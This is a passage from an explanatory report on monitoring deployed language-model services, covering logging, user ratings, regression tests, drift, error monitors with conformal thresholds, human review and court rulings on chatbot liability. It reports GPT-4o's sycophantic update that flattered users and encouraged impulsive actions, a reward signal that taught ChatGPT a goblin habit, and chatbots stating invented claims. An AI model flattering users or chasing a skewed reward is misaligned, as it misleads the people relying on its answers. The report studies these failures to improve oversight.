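| Later actions | The user opened the link and asked nothing more |

An engineer can work backwards from the answer by comparing the retrieved text with the live website:

| What the engineer finds | Where the fault lies | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| No chunk gives the fee for online registration | Search | Change how the application splits or ranks pages |
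| The chunk gives £50, and so does the live page | Source | The department corrects the page |
| The chunk gives £50, but the live page gives £100 | Index | Update the index and find out why it was out of date |
| The chunk gives £100 | Model | Change the instructions or the model |

In the first case the model is also at fault, because it should have declined to give a fee it couldn't find. The engineer can test the diagnosis by adding the missing page and running the question again.

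The engineer can't tell an outdated source from an outdated index without the text as it was when the model answered. GOV.UK Chat replaces a page's chunks when a department changes the page, so the same identifier may lead to different text a week later. The log therefore has to keep either the text or a version number that staff can use to recover it.

OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for monitoring data. *Gen AI*, its conventions for generative AI, lists fields for messages, system instructions, tool calls, retrieved documents and evaluation scores. It has separate fields for the model the application requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that replied, such as "gpt-4-0613", so engineers can spot a change of model that the operator didn't make.

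The conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so an operator has to add the text or version number. They also have no dedicated field for a filter's result or a user's later actions.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software leave instructions, messages and answers out of its logs unless the operator opts in, because they are often sensitive and large. For live services with sensitive data, it recommends storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log. An operator who keeps the default setting may be able to look up how long a wrong answer took without being able to read the answer.

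A complete record can also be hard to assemble. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring, because the parts of an application often run on different servers. If every part records the same identifier for a conversation, staff can join the logs.

Even a complete log records only what the application wrote, not whether it was true. The log helps explain an error once someone has found it, but finding the error takes an expert reader, an automatic check or a reaction from the user.

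### Ratings, complaints and other reactions

Few users rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied an internal coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages but gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 200 responses, or 0.6 per cent. At that rate, the roughly 15,000 questions that GOV.UK Chat handled before its official launch would have produced about 90 ratings.

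The people who give ratings are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or bad. At one of the NIST workshops, one practitioner predicted that people would ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys, or answer only if they were unhappy. Rao and colleagues give no response rates to test this prediction.

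Ratings can also be too generous. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an automated interviewer asked people about a chat they had just had and requested a score. Many gave a perfect 5, but scores based on their interview answers were more spread out, with a significant share of 1s and 2s. The Government Digital Service reports that nearly 70 per cent of users found its 2023 prototype useful, but it judged the early answers not accurate enough for the site.

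Other reactions are more common than ratings but more ambiguous:

| Reaction | What may have gone wrong | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating | The answer was wrong or unclear | The answer was right but unwelcome |
| Complaint | The answer caused a problem | The person objects to the policy |
| Rephrased question | The answer missed the point | The person wants to know something else |
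| Leaving after one answer | The person gave up | The person got what they needed |

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages. They counted praise, rephrasing, requests for missing information, and pointing out a mistake, with or without correcting it, as feedback. In 109 conversations that they labelled by hand, more than half of the follow-up messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. GPT-4o mini identified only 36 per cent of the messages with feedback, and 39 per cent of those it flagged contained none.

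Nam and colleagues used a model to classify the tone of follow-up messages. The model detected a positive or negative tone in about 8 per cent of all messages, more than 13 times the share with ratings. Its labels matched human judgement 75 per cent of the time. But a third of the conversations had only one user message, so they had no follow-up to classify.

A user's departure is even harder to interpret. Developers whose messages had a more negative tone in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in who came back.

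User feedback can still contain information that a model judge misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares improved answers produced with and without a user's feedback. The answers produced with feedback resolved the user's issue more often, but the judge tended to prefer those produced without it. A judge has to guess what the user wanted, which the user already knows, but that knowledge doesn't help much when the answer contains a factual error the user is unaware of.

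### Why confident errors draw few complaints

Someone who asks for a claim deadline usually doesn't know it, so a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one. A benefits adviser would spot the error but wouldn't need to ask. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, noting that a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

The effect on complaints can be large. Imagine that an application gives 10,000 answers, and that users complain about 5 per cent of obvious faults, such as a reply to a different question. They can't tell confident errors from right answers, so they complain about 0.3 per cent of each:

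| Type of answer | Answers | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,000 | 27 |
| Obviously faulty | 300 | 15 |
| Confident error | 700 | 2 |

Confident errors make up 70 per cent of the faults but only about 5 per cent of the complaints. If the team fixed every obvious fault, complaints would fall by a third, but 700 people would still have received wrong answers. Nearly all the remaining complaints would be about correct answers.

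Some users discover the error later. A parent who relied on the answer about Tax-Free Childcare might learn of the £100,000 limit only when HMRC stops the support. They would probably complain to HMRC, which would have to pass the complaint to the Chat team with enough detail to find the conversation. If more than 12 months had passed since the conversation, GDS would have deleted it.

Operators can get better reports from people who ask the chatbot questions they already know the answers to. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group and Which? found faults in GOV.UK Chat because they could check its answers. GDS could have helpline staff and benefits advisers test it this way regularly. It could also ask a sample of users a few weeks later whether their claim went as the chatbot's answer had led them to expect, though many wouldn't reply.

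### When ratings shape the model: GPT-4o in April 2025

Developers can also train a model on users' ratings, but any bias in the ratings can then carry over into the model's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried too hard to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

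During this kind of training, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

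The release checks didn't stop the update. Prepared tests generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users.

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. If users prefer agreeable answers, a more agreeable model will score better in both training and the test.

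OpenAI began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the behaviour was wrong, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good.

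Sycophancy can produce confident errors. The chatbots that accepted a false £25,000 ISA allowance gave the user an agreeable answer, and the user might have rated a correction lower. GDS doesn't train its model, but it could create a similar bias if it chose the model's instructions based on user ratings. Parents may well prefer "Yes, you remain eligible" to an answer that lists the conditions.

Liu and colleagues found other problems with learning from reactions. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with inappropriate requests. Training a model on answers improved using users' criticisms raised its score on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

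### The improvement loop

GDS aims for each new version of GOV.UK Chat to improve at least one of its six quality criteria without making the others worse. A typical cycle has six steps, shown here for the childcare answer:

1. **Find failures.** A reviewer reads the conversation and notices that the answer left out the £100,000 limit.
2. **Group them.** The team finds other answers that omit a limit when the user's figure is close to it.
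3. **Fix the cause.** The team changes the application so that answers about eligibility include the relevant limit.
4. **Add a regression test.** This is a fixed set of questions that the team runs after every change, to check that nothing has got worse. It now includes incomes just below, at and just above several limits.
5. **Release.** A small share of users gets the new version first.
6. **Compare.** Experts mark random samples of answers from before and after the release.

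Grouping failures matters because the cause is rarely clear from a single one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent, mostly in odd metaphors. Staff later broke the answers down by user settings and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other responses.

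The pattern led OpenAI to a reward signal used to train the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to give it an extra instruction in its coding tool.

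No standard test had flagged the habit, but staff could easily count cases once they knew which word to search for. Confident errors share no such word, so reviewers must mark answers as wrong and record the type of mistake before the team can group them.

### Telling a real change from chance

A regression test can give different scores even when nothing has changed. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) gave the same model the same 150 maths problems ten times, with the same instructions and settings. Accuracy ranged from 81.3 to 86.0 per cent. Of the 45 pairs of runs, ten differed by at least 3 percentage points, enough to look like a real improvement or decline.

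The average was 83.9 per cent, so a team that tried ten useless changes and kept the highest-scoring one might believe it had gained 2 points.

A paired test deals with this by comparing the two versions question by question. Say the old version gets 450 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 440. The fall of 2 points could come about in different ways:

| | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Chance of a split this uneven if nothing has changed |
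|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 14 | 4 | About 3% |
| Case B | 35 | 25 | About 25% |

If the change had no effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to be better or worse. Case A is therefore fairly good evidence of a decline, while Case B could easily be due to chance. Arnob found that a paired test raised no false alarms among the ten identical runs.

Comparing samples of live answers is less precise, because users ask different questions before and after a release. With 1,300 marked answers from each version and accuracy near 90 per cent, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 2.3 percentage points. A smaller change would probably go unnoticed, so a team needs both kinds of comparison.

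### Drift and ageing tests

Drift is a change over time in the questions, sources or model that alters the quality of answers. It can happen even if the operator releases no changes.

A change in the mix of questions can lower overall accuracy even if the application handles each subject as well as before. For example, an application might answer 95 per cent of driving questions and 80 per cent of tax questions correctly. If 20 per cent of questions are about tax and the rest are about driving, overall accuracy is 92 per cent. If tax questions rise to half the total in January, when tax returns are due, accuracy falls to 87.5 per cent. A regression test with a fixed mix of questions would show no change.

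An operator can detect such a shift without reference answers by comparing the subjects or wording of users' messages from month to month, but this comparison does not show whether the model's answers have got worse.

A regression test can become wrong when its sources change. For example, if a tax allowance changes in April, a correct new answer fails the old test and an outdated answer passes. Teams can avoid this by linking each test question to its source page and reviewing the expected answer whenever the page changes.

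A provider can also change the model. Running the same questions every day can reveal this, as it did for Full Fact when one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. The operator should sample several answers to each question and look for a lasting shift, because answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed.

Reusing the same questions keeps comparisons fair, but the test becomes less useful as the team keeps choosing changes that raise the score. Participants at the NIST workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve it. An application can get better at 500 familiar questions without getting better at new ones. A team can guard against this by keeping a second set of questions for major releases only and replacing part of the main set with recent questions from the log.

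### Faults that the tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. All three were in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
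| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious mistakes in code | 2 September |
| A change to how the software chose words exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most probable next fragment of text sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4–12 September |

The first fault affected only 0.8 per cent of requests, so an average could still look normal. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, far less than the random variation in Arnob's small test. Some users had repeated problems while others had none, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

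On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first fault much more common. Complaints rose that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the change. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints looked like normal variation, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live systems.

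A similar case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another decline to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, staff lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. They reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, they released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. They fixed it on 10 April.
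- On 16 April, they added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. They removed it on 20 April.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Weeks of testing the length limit showed no decline. When staff later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and plans to release risky changes gradually.

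In both cases, reports from users were essential to finding the faults. Many of those users were programmers, who soon find out if their code doesn't run. Someone who asks GOV.UK Chat about a benefit can't test the answer this way, so a similar decline in its answers could last longer before anyone complained.

### Privacy and retention

People type names, incomes and medical details into public assistants, and GOV.UK Chat's check for personal data lets them through. Removing names from a log may not make it anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents showing that timestamps and activity details could help identify a user.

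Removing more detail also makes errors harder to find. A reviewer needs the user's income to judge the childcare answer, and needs to know whether the user lives in Scotland to judge answers about many benefits. If software deletes these facts, the reviewer can check whether the answer matches a general rule but not whether the rule applies to the user.

Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. During the company's 2025 investigation, these controls protected users but kept engineers from examining many of the faulty answers. Confident errors would be the hardest to examine under such a rule, because few users report them.

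British data protection law sets no fixed period for keeping conversations, but organisations must not keep personal data longer than they need it. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so *Who's in Charge?* used them to study changes over time. Trends in such data describe people who chose to give a rating and may not hold for everyone else.

Operators can preserve what they learn from a conversation after deleting it. When the application fails, staff can write an invented question with the same figures and conditions and add it to the regression test before they delete the original. They can also store technical details, such as the model version and document identifiers, for longer than the messages if those details no longer identify anyone.

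Teams can also analyze conversations in aggregate. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations and gives analysts a summary of each group, so they can study usage without reading individual messages. According to Rao and colleagues, its developers warn that it can't establish for certain what users intended and that more privacy means less detail. A tool like this could show that questions about childcare were increasing, but not that the answers left out the income limit, unless someone had designed it to check for that.

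Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different.

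The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits, and some used in asylum cases. An assistant that only explains published guidance would probably fall outside it. The Act is also not law in Britain, where GOV.UK Chat operates.

The 2024 version of the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so organisations need to check the current text for the starting date. Article 12 covers only the recording of events, so an organisation could comply fully without anyone checking whether the logged answers were right. Separate articles cover accuracy and monitoring after release.

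## What gets past the automatic checks, and who answers for it

An operator can try to make up for the weakness of one check by adding another. A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much this achieves. Suppose an application gives 100,000 answers, of which 10,000 are wrong. When the operator repeats the questions, 6,000 of the wrong answers vary, and the other 4,000 are self-consistent errors. A check catches 80 per cent of the varying errors but only 5 per cent of the self-consistent ones:

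| Kind of error | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying | 6,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Self-consistent | 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the operator adds a second check with the same catch rates, it catches 960 of the remaining varying errors but only 190 of the remaining self-consistent ones, so 3,850 wrong answers still reach users. About 94 per cent of these are self-consistent, compared with 40 per cent of the original errors. Each check alone would catch half of the original errors, so if their misses were independent, only a quarter, or 2,500, would get past both. More get through because both checks miss most self-consistent errors. A third check of the same kind would still leave about 3,480.

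Even 3,850 may be too optimistic an estimate, because it depends on the two checks missing different varying errors. If both use the same set of repeated answers, the second may catch almost none of the errors the first missed.

A weaker check can be more useful if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the second check instead compares answers with official records and catches 40 per cent of both kinds of error. By itself, it would catch 1,000 fewer errors than the original check, but adding it to the original check leaves 3,000 errors, 850 fewer than adding the similar check.

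Every extra check also adds false alarms. If the original check and both candidates wrongly flag 5 per cent of the correct answers they check, either candidate adds about 4,300 false alarms. The similar check catches 1,150 more errors, and the one that uses different evidence catches 2,000 more.

Before adding a check, an operator should therefore ask what information it has that the model and the existing checks lack. A table of current fees adds new facts, as does an expert who knows the exceptions to a rule, but asking the model again does not. Two model judges given the same outdated page have the same evidence, even if different companies made them.

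### Declining to answer

When a check flags an answer, the operator can withhold it, send it to a person or show it with a warning. Withholding answers is called abstention. It reduces coverage (the share of questions that get an answer) but is meant to make the remaining answers more accurate.

Suppose experts have marked 1,000 answers and found 100 of them wrong. A check gives each answer a reliability score from 0 to 1, and the application withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. With invented numbers, the results might be:

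| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 930 | 60 | 30 | 93.5% |
| 0.5 | 840 | 45 | 105 | 94.6% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 33 | 333 | 94.5% |

A threshold of 0.3 removes 40 wrong answers and 30 right ones, a trade most operators would accept. Raising it to 0.5 removes another 15 wrong answers and 75 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as no answer. Raising it to 0.8 removes another 228 right answers without improving accuracy, because the remaining errors score as high as the right answers. The abstention rule in the audit of Apple's on-device model similarly left most ordinary factual questions unanswered.

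The harm from an abstention depends on what the user does next. Someone who gets no answer about a benefit may call a helpline, guess or give up. Abstentions may also be mostly about one subject. An application with 84 per cent coverage could be answering nearly every question about driving licences but only half of those about tax, so an operator needs to measure coverage by topic.

### Setting a threshold from marked answers

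*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores an answer repeatedly while the model is writing it and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The paper tests a simple way to choose a threshold that keeps either misses or false alarms below a set limit. The alarm can stop the answer, trigger a stronger check or bring in a person.

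To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set, which is a collection of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Say the operator wants to miss at most a share ε of wrong answers. If the calibration set contains *n* wrong answers, the method picks the lowest threshold for which:

(number of wrong answers missed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

A higher threshold would also meet the limit, but would raise more false alarms. With 100 wrong answers and a limit of 10 per cent, the monitor may miss at most nine, because (9 + 1)/101 is just under 0.10 and (10 + 1)/101 is over it. The extra 1 in the formula is a safety margin that matters most for small sets. With eight wrong answers, the result would be 1/9, or 11 per cent, even if the monitor missed none.

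This is conformal risk control. Like other conformal methods, it uses marked examples to set limits on future errors without assuming that the scores follow a particular statistical pattern. Its guarantee holds only on average, so if many operators each collected their own calibration set and chose a threshold this way, their miss rates would average no more than 10 per cent, but some would be higher.

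An operator usually has only one calibration set and may want a stronger guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps the miss rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of possible calibration sets. With 100 wrong answers, a 10 per cent limit and 95 per cent confidence, the statistical bound they use would allow three misses instead of nine. To meet the stricter version, the operator has to accept more false alarms or collect more marked answers. If the application is 90 per cent accurate, experts must mark about 1,000 random answers to find 100 wrong ones.

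The operator can limit false alarms instead, using the same calculation on the right answers in the calibration set. But one threshold can't set both rates independently, because once the operator fixes the limit on misses, the false alarm rate depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

#### How the monitors performed

The researchers tested the method on maths problems that two models worked through step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 per cent of them and Mistral-7B solved 26 per cent. A separate model, trained to assess mathematical reasoning, scored each step.

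The simple monitors kept false alarms within the chosen limits. They caught about as many wrong solutions as two more elaborate monitors and raised the alarm sooner, after roughly half the solution. One of the elaborate monitors exceeded the false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5 or 10 per cent. In theory it stays within the limit, but only if the probabilities it relies on, which have to be estimated from data, are accurate.

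Schirmer and colleagues found that the choice of score mattered much more than the choice of monitor. With a false alarm limit near 30 per cent, monitors that used the separate model caught more than 90 per cent of Mistral's wrong solutions. Monitors that used Mistral's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra resources to collect, caught about half. The score also mattered for detecting harmful content. A small model trained to detect harmful text in one dataset caught nearly all of it, while a general safety filter caught less than 80 per cent in a collection of conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot.

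When the monitors were set to limit misses instead of false alarms, they flagged a larger share of Claude's correct solutions than of Mistral's. The paper links this to Claude's higher accuracy, but the false alarm rate is calculated only from correct solutions, so accuracy alone can't explain the difference. A stronger model's mistakes may look more like its correct answers. If so, the same limit on misses will lead to a higher false alarm rate as models improve.

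#### What the guarantee doesn't cover

A monitor can meet a guarantee about misses by withholding so many right answers that the service becomes almost useless. In the example with 10,000 errors, a monitor that may miss at most 10 per cent of errors has to catch 9,000. Even if it catches all 6,000 varying errors, it still needs to catch 3,000 of the 4,000 self-consistent ones. If the self-consistent errors have the same distribution of scores as right answers, any threshold that flags 75 per cent of them also flags 75 per cent of the 90,000 right answers. The application would then withhold 67,500 right answers, and about 4 per cent of the answers it still gave would be wrong.

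The guarantee also assumes that the calibration set and the live answers come from the same mix, so it can fail if the live mix drifts. Suppose a monitor misses 5 per cent of errors about driving and 30 per cent of errors about tax. If tax accounts for a fifth of the errors in the calibration set, the overall miss rate is 10 per cent. If tax accounts for half the errors in January, the miss rate rises to 17.5 per cent, although neither the model nor the monitor has changed. Even in a normal month, the monitor misses 30 per cent of tax errors, so the overall figure understates the miss rate for someone asking about tax.

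The marks used to calibrate the monitor also have to be right. Maths problems are easy to mark because their answers are known. With questions about public guidance, a marker who doesn't notice that an answer leaves out an exception will mark a confident error as correct, and the monitor's threshold will then reflect that mistake.

### Human review

A person can review an answer before or after the user receives it. Review beforehand can prevent harm, but if someone had to spend two minutes checking each GOV.UK Chat answer before it was sent, the tool would work more like an email helpdesk. Review afterwards doesn't delay the user and can improve later versions, but the operator can correct the original answer only by contacting the person who received it.

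At two minutes each, reviewing all 100,000 answers in the example would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years' work for one person. Reviewing only the 9,500 answers that the original check flags, of which 5,000 are wrong and 4,500 are right, would take about 320 hours. But even a very good reviewer would never see the 5,000 wrong answers that the check misses.

Two minutes may also be too short. To check the answer about capital gains tax on a house given to a sister, a reviewer who isn't a tax specialist would have to find the rule on gifts between relatives and work out how it applies. A reviewer with a long queue may instead approve the answer because it seems sensible.

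Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even when evidence against it is available. Confident errors can easily produce it because their wording gives a reviewer no reason to check them. The audit of Apple's model found that the visible features of an answer barely indicate whether it is right, so a reviewer who doesn't look anything up must rely almost entirely on what they already know.

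Ordinary performance figures can hide the problem, as they can with a model judge. In the example, a reviewer who approved every unflagged answer would be right 94 per cent of the time, and might look better than a slower colleague who checked each one properly.

An operator can measure how often reviewers miss errors by adding answers with known errors to the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. To separate automation bias from a lack of knowledge, it can show half the reviewers the model's answer along with the question, and ask the other half to answer the question from the guidance before they see the model's answer. Suppose the reviewers who start with the model's answer catch 60 of 100 planted errors and the others catch 80 of 100. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The planted errors should come from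 real mistakes in the log.

Reviewers help most when they have evidence that the automatic checks didn't use. A benefits adviser may know that people often forget to count bank interest as income, and could see that the childcare answer needed to mention the limit. A reviewer who sees only the answer and the retrieved passages will overlook a missing page, just as a groundedness check does. Reviewers benefit from seeing the full conversation and having access to the live website and specialist manuals, with enough time to use them.

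Even careful reviewers make mistakes, as trained annotators did in Amazon's study of groundedness. A second reviewer can help with the most serious cases, especially if they don't know what the first one decided.

### Warnings and source links

If neither a check nor a reviewer stops a wrong answer, the user is the last person who can catch it. Operators usually try to help by warning that AI can make mistakes and linking to the sources, as GOV.UK Chat does.

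There is a good case for them because they cost little, don't delay the answer and let people decide how much checking a question needs. Users also have information that the operator lacks. A parent who opens the page on Tax-Free Childcare can compare the limit with their whole income, which the tool didn't collect.

But people have to open the links and act on the warnings for either to help. Most participants in the Government Digital Service's user research understood that the tool can be wrong, but that doesn't show whether they would check its answers. Schirmer and colleagues point out that wrong answers are especially likely to create false beliefs in people who overestimate a model's abilities.

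To see how much checking would be needed, suppose 3,850 wrong answers reach users, 20 per cent of the users open a link, and half of those notice the error. Users would then notice only 385 of the errors. These percentages are invented, but an operator can measure the first by counting how often people open the links. It could estimate the second by asking test users whether an answer is right and giving some of them a wrong one.

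If the search retrieved the wrong page, users can also check the link carefully and still come away with more confidence in the error.

Someone who took a standing warning seriously would have to check every answer, so the tool would save them little time. A warning on flagged answers only would be more informative, because in the example about 53 per cent of the answers flagged by the original check are wrong, compared with 5.5 per cent of the rest. But the rest include 3,800 of the 4,000 self-consistent errors, and people might trust unflagged answers more because they carry no warning.

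### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have started to consider whether an organisation can rely on users to check what its software tells them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

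The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the policy page on the airline's website, under which requests made after travel were not eligible. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two flights for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt's claim amounted to negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently gave them untrue or misleading information, that they reasonably relied on it and that they lost money as a result. The tribunal rejected the airline's defences:

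| Air Canada's defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| It was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot | The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there |
| Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the website | The airline didn't explain why that page was more trustworthy, or why customers should check one part of the site against another |
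| Its contract terms excluded liability | The airline didn't provide the relevant terms |

The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. Many operators would make the same argument about source links as the second defence. The tribunal found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer even though the correct rule was one click away.

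Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount might be, but the call didn't expose the error either. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found no evidence that the employee had discussed whether passengers could apply after travelling. Moffatt had no reason to question that part of the chatbot's answer.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case may not have involved a language model. The tribunal ruled against the airline because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not say how much testing or monitoring would have been enough. An operator with good records of its tests could at least try to argue that it had taken reasonable care. A groundedness check against the linked page would probably have flagged the chatbot's answer, because the answer directly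 contradicted the page.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. On 28 May 2026, it granted an interim injunction to two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). Google's search box had suggested searching for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", and the overview for that search described the business as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publishers to subscription traps and to other companies they had no connection with.

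The overview cited a law firm's article as a source. The link worked and the article covered a related subject, but it did not mention the publishers, so it did not support the claim.

The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. On 10 February the overview's main points were still similar. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

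| Google's defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| It only displayed other people's information, so it was liable only after notice of an obvious violation | The overview used its own words and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained |
| Users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly | The chance to disprove a statement through further research doesn't remove liability for making it |
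| Customer reviews supported the criticism | Reviews by unknown users didn't prove the claims, and none mentioned the invented connections |
| Liability would make AI in search impossible | Google raised this at the hearing but offered no evidence |
| The overview had since changed | Google had given no binding promise, and the claims could appear again |

The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline when it considered the links. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview was also complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to open every link to be safe. These are legal judgements about what a reasonable reader would do, and the court did not rely on measurements of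 how often people open links.

A clearer warning might have removed one of the court's points, but probably not the main one. Google had already argued on the assumption that users knew about the risk of error, and the court held that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't normally excuse it.

The court accepted that a search engine can't investigate every website it lists, but held that Google could compare its own summary with the pages behind it, which is essentially a groundedness check. The court suggested that the duty to check might start only when someone complains, but refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Google had not made the comparison even after the complaints, and had not shown that its system had verified the damaging claims in any way.

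Unlike the Canadian claim, this one did not depend on negligence. Under the German rule, a court can order someone who directly causes a violation to stop, whether or not they were at fault, so evidence of careful testing would not have defeated the injunction. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company invests heavily so that "the vast majority of answers" are accurate. That may be true, but high average accuracy does not rebut a complaint about one false statement.

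Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary and the court's theory of liability as unusual. The ruling was not final when the court issued it. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The court also rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, and the court rejected it because they hadn't shown that the claim was false.

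#### A different view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI summaries that named its brands when listing cheaper imitations. The court dismissed the claim, holding that a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI summary as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create its own content. In the court's view, the content depended on what other people had published, and Google did not steer it.

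The two cases involved different legal questions. The perfume company had to show that Google was using its trademarks in Google's own commercial communication, and it did not complain that the summaries were false. The disagreement may also come partly from the facts, since the Berlin summaries reported comparisons that existed on other websites, while the Munich overview added connections that appeared on none. On that reading, an operator is responsible for claims its sources don't support, and less responsible for claims they do support.

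But this doesn't fully reconcile the two rulings. LG München I also held Google responsible for claims that might have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them, as almost any summary does with its sources.

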